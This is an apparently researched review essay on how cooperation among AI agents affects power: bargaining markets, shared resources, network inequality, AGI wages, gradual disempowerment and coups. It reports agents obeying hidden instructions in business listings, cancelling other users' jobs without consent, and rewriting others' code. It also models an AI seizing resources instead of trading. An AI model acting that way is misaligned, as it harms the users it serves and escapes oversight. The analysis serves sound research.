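| **Every coder is responsible for safety** | No reliable improvement |
| **A group chat** | Some improvement with two models |
| **A written statement of the safety requirements** | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
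| **One coder is in charge of safety** | Effective with three models, uneven with two |
| **One coder in charge, plus the written statement** | The most reliable, about as safe as a single agent |

Making one agent responsible often worked, unlike making everybody responsible. That agent also had permission to change any part of the program, so it could fix problems in other agents' modules. The written statement seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious in their own modules, without leading them to test the whole program more often.

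An agent that keeps to its own module may just be following instructions closely, as developers train agents to do. An agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can cause other kinds of harm. The project manager had given each coder one part of the program, and nobody had the job of checking that the whole program was safe. All five models were versions of Claude, so teams using other companies' models may behave differently.

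### The team's ability and each member's power

The forum experiments are the best evidence here that cooperation multiplies power. The agents being compared had the same model, time and number of colleagues, so the higher scores must have come from what they shared. Many of the other gains could be due to extra computation, and the Minecraft results show that cooperation can reduce ability as well as increase it.

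Nearly all these experiments measure what the team produces, but according to dependence theory, each agent can reach more of its own goals. The members work on a goal a user gave them, so this is strict cooperation, not exchange. If a team finds the board members of 70 companies, the user can do something new, but it doesn't follow that any subagent can.

Members of some teams may have less power than they would alone. In Samway and colleagues' study, each worker agent saw only the part of the task that the lead agent gave it. A worker that explored how a program handles dates did not get to decide how the team used its findings, whereas a single agent controls the whole job. The team's power grew, but the lead and the user held most of the control over it.

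The forum teams are a more promising case for individual gains. Any member could read another member's discovery, use it in its own solution and submit the result. Each member therefore probably scored higher than it would have alone, and sharing a discovery did not take it away from the member that made it. But Wang and colleagues recorded only the best score in each team, so a team in which one agent did very well and nine learned nothing would look the same as one in which all ten improved.

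*CooperBench* comes closer to giving agents their own goals, since each had its own feature to write. But its baseline was one agent writing both features. To find out whether the partners made each other more powerful, we would also need to know how often each could write its own feature when working alone.

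## How gains are shared when AI agents trade and form networks

When several AI agents work on one user's task, that user keeps whatever they produce. When agents trade on behalf of different people, those people have to share the gain. Suppose a weak agent pays $19 for something its user values at $25, and a stronger agent would have got it for $15. The user gains $6 but would have gained $10 with the stronger agent. If the weak agent pays $30, the user loses $5 and would have been better off with no deal.

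### Bargaining over a price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over cars, electronics and homes with real list prices. The agents ran on nine language models, and each model played both buyer and seller. The researchers gave the seller's agent the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent its user's budget.

To measure the effect of unequal skill, the researchers compared pairs of models on the 39 sales that every pair had completed. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 as one of three weak ones. The discounts in the table come from the experiment. The last two columns apply them to an invented car with a list price of $20,000 that cost the seller $16,000.

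| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Price of the car | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $18,778 | $2,778 |
| **GPT-3.5** | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $19,402 | $3,402 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $16,530 | $530 |

The buyer with the weak agent pays $624 more than the buyer with the strong one, but still gets $598 off the list price. If this buyer would otherwise have paid the list price, the agent was worth having. The seller with the weak agent also makes a profit, though a much smaller one. When Zhu and colleagues report that such sellers earn up to 14% less, they are measuring the fall in the average price. Profit can fall much further, because the seller's cost makes up most of the price. In the car example, the price falls by 12% and the profit by 81%.

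Comparing only the sales that every pair completed leaves out the deals that failed. Over the whole experiment, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much profit as GPT-3.5 when selling. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but closed so few deals that it made less in total than the best sellers. An agent that insists on a large share of the gain may often lose the deal, so that neither side gains.

Some weak agents left their users below the baseline. The researchers had told the agents to refuse any deal over the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%, compared with about 2% and 1% for GPT-4.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary shopping, because some budgets were deliberately set too low for any acceptable deal. But several models also paid more than the list price when they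 had plenty to spend, often after telling the seller their budget.

Agents tended to accept any price within the buyer's budget, so the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller for the largest budgets than for the smallest. A careless agent can therefore get a rich user a worse deal than it would get a poor one.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer models with real people and their belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded without consulting the employee. In the market whose deals counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

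For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given that the average price was about $20. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Users with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

A seller who would have accepted $20 for the bike still gains from getting $38. Most Haiku users probably gained something from their deals, since the agents knew roughly what prices their users wanted, but Anthropic did not measure how much better off each user was than without trading. Employees exchanged only the goods traded in the all-Opus market, so no deal that Haiku made was carried out. A strong agent can also leave its user no better off than without trading, as when one bought a snowboard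 identical to the one its user already owned.

The users hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps they cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. But people who cannot tell that their agent is weak have no reason to replace it. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not clearly change its prices or its chance of selling, so tougher instructions may not make up for a weaker model.

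### Effects on everyone else in the market

With many buyers and sellers, an agent's choices also affect people who are not part of the deal. At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets in which customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors from businesses' agents. A customer gained only if an order met every requirement:

customer's gain = value of the order − price paid

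An order was worth twice the usual price of its items to the customer, or zero if anything was missing. Suppose a customer needs parking and wants a meal that usually costs $20. With parking, the meal is worth $40 to the customer, so buying it for $18 brings a gain of $22. Buying it for $15 from a restaurant without parking brings a loss of $15.

Agents on leading models had to search for restaurants and ask about details, but their customers still gained more in total than they would have by choosing the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes without checking anything else. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Qwen3-14B did badly, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying from restaurants for no apparent reason. These totals do not show how many individual customers ended up with a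 loss.

The businesses' shares depended heavily on who replied first. With every model, customers' agents chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If the offers are equally good, choosing the first only changes which business gets the sale, but if a later offer is better, the customer loses as well. The advantage of replying first also gives businesses a reason to invest in faster replies instead of better food, and they could all become faster without changing who wins.

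In exchange experiments with people, having more possible partners often strengthens a trader's position. But in Bansal and colleagues' market, showing agents 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses, so the extra choice gave them little bargaining power and more chances to pick a poor match.

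Dishonest businesses could also take sales from honest ones. When a business hid instructions to customers' agents in its description, agents running on some weaker models often sent all their payments to that business, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

But a better agent can also benefit the people it trades with. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 243 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player. In one game, players could let an AI model take their turns. In the others, it could only advise them or comment on their plans. The researchers report that delegation by some players raised unaided players' gains by 21.6%.

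This is probably because people favoured cautious one-for-one swaps, while the AI model proposed trades that created more value for the two players together. When players value chips differently, a better trade can leave both with more. In a car sale, by contrast, once the buyer and seller have agreed to trade, every dollar off the price is a dollar less for the seller.

The 21.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Players chose when to delegate, so games with more delegation may have differed in other ways. Groups that could delegate achieved about 62% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier study, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Players may also be reluctant to use the option that helps others most. When asked what they would use next time, 44% chose the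 adviser and only 19% chose the delegate.

### Sharing a limited resource

Agents that never trade can still affect each other's users if they draw on the same budget or calendar. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served every user with a group of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The table gives results for two Claude models, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

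| What the users shared | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **A queue for software changes** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **A clinic's calendar** | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Giving each user a separate agent did worse than having one agent serve everybody in every row. A group of separate agents that cannot communicate is a closer baseline for judging whether cooperation helps, because one agent serving everybody is already a form of cooperation. With the computing budget, groups that couldn't communicate achieved only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, so being able to send messages made the users much better off. But in the clinic, where agents that couldn't send messages could still read shared notes about the patients, these groups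 did as well as or better than groups that could send messages with four of the five models.

Part of the problem with the computing budget was that many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four agents to 16. Agents on GPT and Qwen models, meanwhile, cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Users gained as a group, but those whose jobs were cancelled lost out, as the nine families did when one family took over the irrigation.

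Other losses came from bad timing. In another test, groups of users ordered food or booked travel together, and one member of each group had a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents. The agent placing the order was nearly always sent the request, but had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the rule.

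Separate agents therefore do not necessarily do worse than a single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 groups from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, though the single agent had not received those instructions.

Agents can also waste a resource because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two resources, and the group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six chose A and at least two chose B. When the researchers gave each agent in a group a different random number, nine of 24 groups finished all eight jobs. The overall share of agents choosing A barely changed, but those choices were distributed more usefully across the groups. The numbers carried no information about the resources, so they seem to have helped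 only by giving identical agents a reason to behave differently.

### Links and attention

Castelfranchi expects agents who already have power to gain more of it, as people can through reputation. Researchers have looked for similar patterns among AI agents, often using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything.

Copying is one possible cause. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents on 13 language models chose among 48 songs. The Gini coefficient of the songs' popularity averaged 0.446 when the agents chose independently, 0.706 when they had some information about each other's choices, and 0.794 when this influence was stronger. On average, seeing others' choices increased inequality less among models that reason before answering than among people in the original experiment,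 and more among the other models. Agents choosing whom to work with might copy each other in the same way.

If newcomers choose between Ben and Carla in proportion to their existing clients, Ben's share stays about the same, but if every newcomer goes to whoever has more clients, the leader's share keeps growing. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports that a network built by Gemini 1.5 Flash looked more like the second case. But the model was given only the number of links each member had, so it had little else to base its choices on.

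In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), networks of agents grew over 100 steps. The agents read each other's messages and decided how much to communicate with each sender. Agents on stronger models usually became more influential, but agents told to explain answers became more influential than agents told to check them, even when the checkers ran on a better model.

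This concentration helped the group when the central agents were reliable, because true information then spread further, but unreliable central agents made false information spread further. Reducing the favoured agents' influence improved the group's answers only when those agents were the less capable ones. The experiment is weaker evidence that concentration arises by itself, because the researchers' rules made prominent kinds of agent more likely to meet new partners.

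Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers study a network they had not designed. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers its first 12 days. Upvotes were distributed much more unequally across accounts than posts were, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 compared with 0.601. Only about 1% of links between commenters and authors ran in both directions. Accounts that joined early received many more upvotes, but they also had more time to collect them.

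Later measurements depend on what the researchers counted. In the 30 days covered by *MoltGraph* (2026), the top 1% of agents had 29% of all engagement and about 46% of the positions that connect other agents. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10% received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also describes very uneven activity but reports that no agents gained lasting authority.

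Upvotes are a poor measure of power. Half of the accounts in Price and colleagues' data were active for less than two and a half minutes, which means many of the accounts without upvotes had barely taken part. People rather than agents may also have run some of the accounts. Even an agent with thousands of upvotes has trust capital only if others become more willing to rely on it or do what it wants.

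### From small advantages to large fortunes

Money is a more direct measure, and an early lead can grow quickly if agents keep reinvesting their winnings. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a betting market in which agents put their stakes into a common pool and the winners divided it. In every run, the agent with the most accurate information held at least 99.9% of the wealth after 40 rounds.

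Such an outcome does not require an enormous advantage. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, and each round the better-informed one's wealth grows by 20% relative to the other's. After 40 rounds it has 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, times as much, which is more than 99.9% of the total. Castelfranchi's argument depends on this kind of faster growth. But the market was constant-sum by design, so whatever the leader gained, the other agents lost. Copies of the same agent with identical information also ended up with unequal wealth, so greater wealth did not always mean better information.

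Trade that creates value can still concentrate money if the rules are badly designed. In the simulated town of *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), extra spending reached firms but not households. Agents earned money and held on to it, and firms had no incentive to change wages or prices when they sold out. Windfalls therefore stayed with the firms no matter how capable the language model was.

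Evidence from working economies is scarce. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) covers one with only about 22 participants. On 19 October 2026, the top four had a share of 97.2%. Within a week, a score that took taxes and refunds into account had a Gini coefficient of about 0.58, compared with about 0.75 for a rawer measure of activity. The redistribution may explain the difference, but with so few participants, the score's true Gini coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.72.

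### Unequal access to agents

People also start with unequal access to agents. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between having any agent, having better agents and having more of them. They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. First, someone with a thousand agents can delegate work much as an employer with a large staff does, whereas someone using a spreadsheet still has to do the work. Second, agents compete directly with each other. For example, a landlord's agent may bargain with a tenant's.

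These advantages could compound. A large firm can use its data to build better agents, attract more customers with them and collect more data. Poorer users may also depend more on a single agent because they have fewer alternatives, and suffer more when it fails.

The main counter-argument is that AI is rapidly getting cheaper. Sharp and colleagues accept that falling prices could let small firms do work that used to need a large staff, and let consumers' agents compare prices and spot deceptive offers. The table shows how many agents two users could run, one spending $10 a month and the other $1,000, if the price of a capable agent fell tenfold and then tenfold again.

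| Monthly price of an agent | Agents for $10 | Agents for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **$100** | 0 | 10 |
| **$10** | 1 | 100 |
| **$1** | 10 | 1,000 |

If the poorer user needs help with a benefits claim, the first price cut determines whether they get it, and the richer user loses nothing. But the richer user still has a hundred times as many agents trying to buy tickets when both want to go to the same concert. Cheaper agents can therefore increase everyone's power-to while leaving their relative power unchanged.

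A hundred times as many agents may not bring a hundred times the advantage. Very similar agents tend to repeat each other's work, and in the forum experiments a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten. Better models may not bring a proportional advantage either. A user who gets last year's best model cheaply will still face opponents with this year's, but the difference matters less if the older model already bargains well enough. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

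*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that unequal agents may still improve on present inequalities. Online platforms already have great power over their users, and an agent that searches and compares for its user could reduce that power. But cloud providers, software platforms and banks can decide which services an agent may use and on what terms, so a shopper whose agent frees them from one website may come to depend on the company that runs the agent.

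## What happens when the strong no longer need the weak

In most of the exchanges described so far, the stronger party needed something from the weaker one. Even the middle person in a row of three traders earned nothing without the two at the ends, so those two could gain by uniting. If the strong stop depending on the weak, a strike or boycott does not harm them.

Anyone who expects cooperation to spread power is assuming that the powerful will keep needing other people. The theory of comparative advantage makes this look likely, because even an agent that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one.

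### Comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo made this argument about countries in 1817, but it works for any two agents. Suppose that in an hour a strong agent can make 10 designs or 10 repairs, and a weak agent can make 1 design or 4 repairs. The strong agent is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to make one design, the strong agent could make only one repair, while the weak agent could make four. The weak agent therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, because it gives up fewer designs for each repair.

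The strong and weak agents both gain if they trade one design for two repairs. The strong agent makes the design in the time it would need for one repair, and gets two repairs in return. The weak agent does the two repairs in half an hour and gets a design that would have taken it an hour.

They would also both gain at any other rate between one and four repairs per design. At 1.1 repairs, nearly all the benefit goes to the weak agent, and at 3.9 nearly all of it goes to the strong one. As Econlib notes in an article on AI, comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. According to the article, people will probably keep the work for which human time is cheaper than computing. For example, a radiologist might concentrate on cases that need judgement and context while AI reads thousands of other scans.

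### When taking over pays better

Ricardo's argument compares trading with leaving each other alone, but a strong agent may have a third option. Suppose the weak agent owns a workshop where the strong agent, a program, could run a copy of itself. To keep the figures simple, assume the strong agent wants only repairs and the weak agent wants only designs.

| What happens | Repairs the strong agent gets per hour | Designs the weak agent gets per hour |
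|---|---|---|
| **They leave each other alone** | 10 | 1 |
| **They trade one design for two repairs** | 12 | 2 |
| **The strong agent rents the workshop for five designs an hour** | 15 | 5 |
| **The strong agent seizes the workshop** | 20 | 0 |

The strong agent would get at most 13 repairs an hour by trading, even at the best possible price. Seizing the workshop gives it 20, because the copy makes 10 repairs an hour instead of the weak agent's four. If the seizure uses up the equivalent of 80 repairs, the strong agent makes up the loss in 10 hours compared with trading at the price in the table.

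The workshop produces 20 items an hour whether the strong agent rents it or seizes it. The extra production comes from having a better worker in the workshop, and force only determines who gets it. The weak agent would do best by renting out the workshop, but only if something stops the strong agent from seizing it.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also argues, about superintelligent AI, that trade benefits both sides only under certain conditions and that an agent that can take what it wants doesn't have to trade. The horses in the title illustrate a further problem. After tractors arrived, a horse may still have had a comparative advantage in some job, but a farmer had little reason to keep a horse whose work was worth less than its feed.

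### Wages when AI can do every job

Even if nobody uses force, the strong may come to need the weak less. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power. He assumes that computing power grows without limit while the number of people does not.

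Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and shows that in this economy AI eventually takes part in all such work. Suppose every machine a factory sells needs one design and one repair, AI makes all the designs, and people make four repairs an hour. More computing power produces more designs, but the factory still sells only four machines an hour until AI starts making repairs too. People may keep some jobs that the economy can grow without, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment.

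Wages do not fall to zero when AI can do people's jobs, because computing power remains scarce and a person's work saves some of it. But employers will not pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the job. Suppose all human work is worth 10 units of computing power. If the economy's computers supply another 10 units, workers receive half of all income. If the computers supply 90 units, workers receive 10%, and if they supply 990, workers receive 1%, although their total pay is the same in all three cases.

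Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He accepts that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce resources. Individual workers can also lose, especially if a technical advance suddenly automates the last job that needed their skills.

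Workers in this model may have more power-to than they do today, since higher wages buy more, but they have much less power-over. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working now, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI economy nobody would miss us. A union's members could therefore be well paid and still have no hope of winning a strike.

These results are a forecast for the long run. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure for the brain, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. However, the computer estimate dates from 2023, and computing has grown quickly since.

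### Rulers who need their people

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments and culture. They argue that institutions serve people largely because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve them, even if nobody plans to take power.

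Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on workers. A general strike would cost it most of its income, so it has to listen to them. If it later gets 90% from taxes on AI companies, the same strike costs it only 10%. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give the state more influence over what citizens believe, making it harder for them to organise. They say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

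*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such governments to those that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to care about their citizens. It proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. Oil doesn't always have this effect, though. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government still provides generous public services. This suggests that a government's responsiveness depends not only on its need for taxpayers but also on the institutions the country had before the money arrived.

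Arendt argued that a government's weapons are useful only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. AI could remove this check if it did their jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) describes three dangers from people who set out to seize power: leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others use, and a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

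The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose each person needed has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plot. If the plotters need 100 people, the chance that nobody does so is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number to five, the chance rises to about 77%. In reality, one refusal often encourages others, which makes large plots even harder to carry out.

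### Resistance along the way

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out how people would respond. He focuses on Kulveit and colleagues and on a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects resistance and conflict to slow, divert or reverse such trends.

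Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as savers do in a bank run. Widespread fear of losing control to AI could therefore provoke mass movements or political upheaval long before AI is capable of taking over. He calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity".

This is a good reason not to extend current trends in a straight line. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička uses historical comparisons to illustrate possibilities, not to make predictions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about dependence, workers also have much more leverage if they strike while the government still needs their taxes than if they wait until later.

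Researchers can already study how people give up control to AI on a small scale, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does using real conversations with AI assistants. The paper distinguishes disempowerment in a particular situation from the permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues predict, and does not count deferring to an assistant as harmful in itself. But it suggests how the first kind might lead to the second. Before people compete with fully independent AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their human members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want, though that last step is still a prediction.

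### Law and property

In the workshop example, the weak agent does best when it owns the workshop and can make the strong agent pay rent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that law could protect people in a similar way, by making trade more attractive to AI than force. The paper focuses on AI that has goals its makers did not intend and is roughly as capable as people, within a wide margin.

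Today, such an AI could not own anything or enforce a contract, and its owner could delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell lists the payoff for people first, then for AI.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People do not attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court could punish the winner. They therefore propose letting AI own property and make enforceable contracts for ordinary things, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. A deal in the model is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

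They leave out impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals are needed. That is true only if the parties are patient enough. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than attacking would gain. Trade can catch up only if the loss of value is below 0.06% per deal. With one deal a day, that is about 20% a year, so a fairly patient party would still prefer to trade. A small daily risk that the other side will attack has much the same effect as impatience.

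In this model, even very patient parties might fight. If people are sure that AI is about to attack, their payoff is 1,000 if they attack too and zero if they offer to trade. Contract rights make peace possible, but each side also has to believe that the other prefers peace.

Salib and Goldstein cite cases in which trade seems to have reduced conflict. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people could copy themselves and do the other side's work. Salib and Goldstein accept that very powerful AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, in which case their proposal would not help.

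Letting AI own property could also speed up the loss of human economic power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes special companies for AI agents to act through, responds to this objection that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies.

Law can also create dependence directly. A president who has to win elections needs voters even if the economy does not need their work. But this protection lasts only while somebody can remove a president who ignores an election result. The AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues describe would eliminate that check.

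### Rivalry among the owners of AI

Davidson doubts that gradual change would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he points out that people would still own the companies, computers and land after wages disappeared. If AI earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. He thinks it more likely that a few owners and officials would keep their power while everyone else lost theirs, unless the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its owners do not want.

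Taxing AI could protect everyone else, but only if governments want to share the money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that motive. For people who own little, it may not matter much whether their former power goes to AI or to a small elite.

Competition might push the elite to give up control too. A company that lets AI make its decisions could overtake one that waits for its directors. Davidson replies that only a few governments and companies lead in AI, that they deal with each other repeatedly, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He says his argument would be weaker in a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their products. In that world,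 many customers prefer AI that flatters them, and agreement is much harder to reach.

Rivalry among owners could help ordinary people if the rivals need their support. In the exchange experiments, a second buyer helped traders who had something to sell. Two AI companies may also compete for customers, or two parties for votes. But if people's work is worth little and their votes no longer count, adding rivals will not give people more to bargain with.

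*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving everyone a loyal AI agent would also not be enough, because agents serving people with different goals may struggle to coordinate, while companies and states can act as one. For example, a thousand tenants might each have an excellent agent, but if some want lower rent and others want better heating, their landlord's agent can deal with them one at a time. Each tenant may be able to do more than before and still have less influence over the landlord. The post concludes that people also need institutions, perhaps including a state, designed to protect their power.

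### Being able to do without AI

Other people may grow more dependent on AI as its owners come to need them less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation can have the legal right and the technical means to switch off an AI system, but be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. For example, a hospital that uses AI to schedule every operation could switch it off at any time, but would then have to cancel operations until staff relearned how to schedule them by hand.

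Organisations can avoid much of this dependence by maintaining independent backup systems, keeping staff who know how to do the work, and testing whether they can switch over. These precautions cost money every year, and a competitor that skips them can charge less until its system fails.

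## How each view shapes the design of multi-agent systems

The designer of a multi-agent system must decide what the agents know about each other, whose wishes they follow and what groups of them may do together. A designer who believes that cooperation multiplies power will concentrate on helping agents find partners. If cooperation only redistributes power, it matters more whose interests each agent serves and how far those interests conflict. A designer who expects cooperation to concentrate power may want agents to look after the people with the least power.

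### Helping agents find partners

In the 1990s, Sichman, Conte, Castelfranchi and Demazeau turned dependence theory into a procedure that programs can follow, which they called a social reasoning mechanism. In Sichman and Demazeau's 2001 version, each agent keeps a record of every other agent's goals, actions, resources and plans. Agents can enter or leave the system at any time, and none has to help another.

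An agent uses these records to choose a goal, then a plan, and then a partner. Suppose a researcher wants to write two papers, an ordinary one on social simulation and a more prestigious one that also needs a section on multi-agent systems. Nobody in her laboratory can write that section, so she works on the ordinary paper. When two colleagues arrive who can write it, she switches to the prestigious one. If she had chosen by importance alone, she would have started a paper she could not finish.

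She now has to choose between the two newcomers. For each, she works out whether the newcomer also needs her and, if so, whether for the same goal or a different one. She then repeats the reasoning using the plans she believes the newcomer has. If the result is the same, the newcomer probably sees the situation as she does and will need less persuading. The table shows the resulting order of preference.

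| Who needs whom | Would the other agent agree? | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Each needs the other for the same goal** | Yes | First |
| **Each needs the other for the same goal** | Not clear | Joint second |
| **Each needs the other for different goals** | Yes | Joint second |
| **Each needs the other for different goals** | Not clear | Third |
| **Only the first agent needs the other** | – | Last |

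The newcomer makes a similar calculation after receiving the researcher's proposal. A newcomer who doesn't want the paper to exist, or could write it alone, refuses. A newcomer who wants the paper but has no plan for producing it accepts. If the newcomer has a plan that also requires help, they accept only if the researcher is among the partners they would have chosen.

Even a failed proposal can correct an agent's mistaken belief about another agent. Suppose the researcher asks a colleague to typeset a paper in LaTeX, and the colleague replies that they don't know how. She corrects her record of the colleague's skills and will not make the same mistake again. Agents in this design never lie and know their own abilities perfectly, so what an agent says about itself overrides anything others have inferred about it. Sichman and Demazeau point out that without this assumption, an agent might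 claim skills it lacks to gain power.

The records also reduce the number of messages agents send. An agent that joins a group of 50 introduces itself to the other 49 once, and later approaches only those likely to help. But the records don't show how busy each agent is, so too many agents may approach the same partner. Sichman and Demazeau planned to add each agent's existing commitments to the records later.

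They implemented the mechanism in two programs, including DEPINT. In *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies* (2023), Falcone and Sapienza studied a similar design in a simulated world of coloured blocks. Each of six agents wanted a stack of two blue blocks and two light blocks on the table. Three could move only cylinders and cones, and the other three only cubes and spheres. Agents posted requests on a shared board and looked there for another agent that needed something in return.

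The agents differed in their own competence and in the competence they required of a partner. Falcone and Sapienza expected dependence networks to have a strong effect, but had not foreseen that choosing partners by trust could work against that effect. The table shows average scores out of six over 1,000 runs.

| Conditions | Partner needs a rating above 0.25 | Partner needs a rating above 0.75 |
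|---|---|---|
| **Repeated help, most trusted partner first** | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| **Help only once, random choice among acceptable partners** | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| **As above, but every agent's competence is 0.4 or 0.9** | 1.55 | 1.57 |

When agents could ask for help repeatedly, the less choosy ones did better. Their partners succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 76% for the choosiest agents' partners, but they delegated about five times as large a share of their tasks. A failed attempt did little harm because they could try again. When agents could get help only once, the choosier ones did slightly better.

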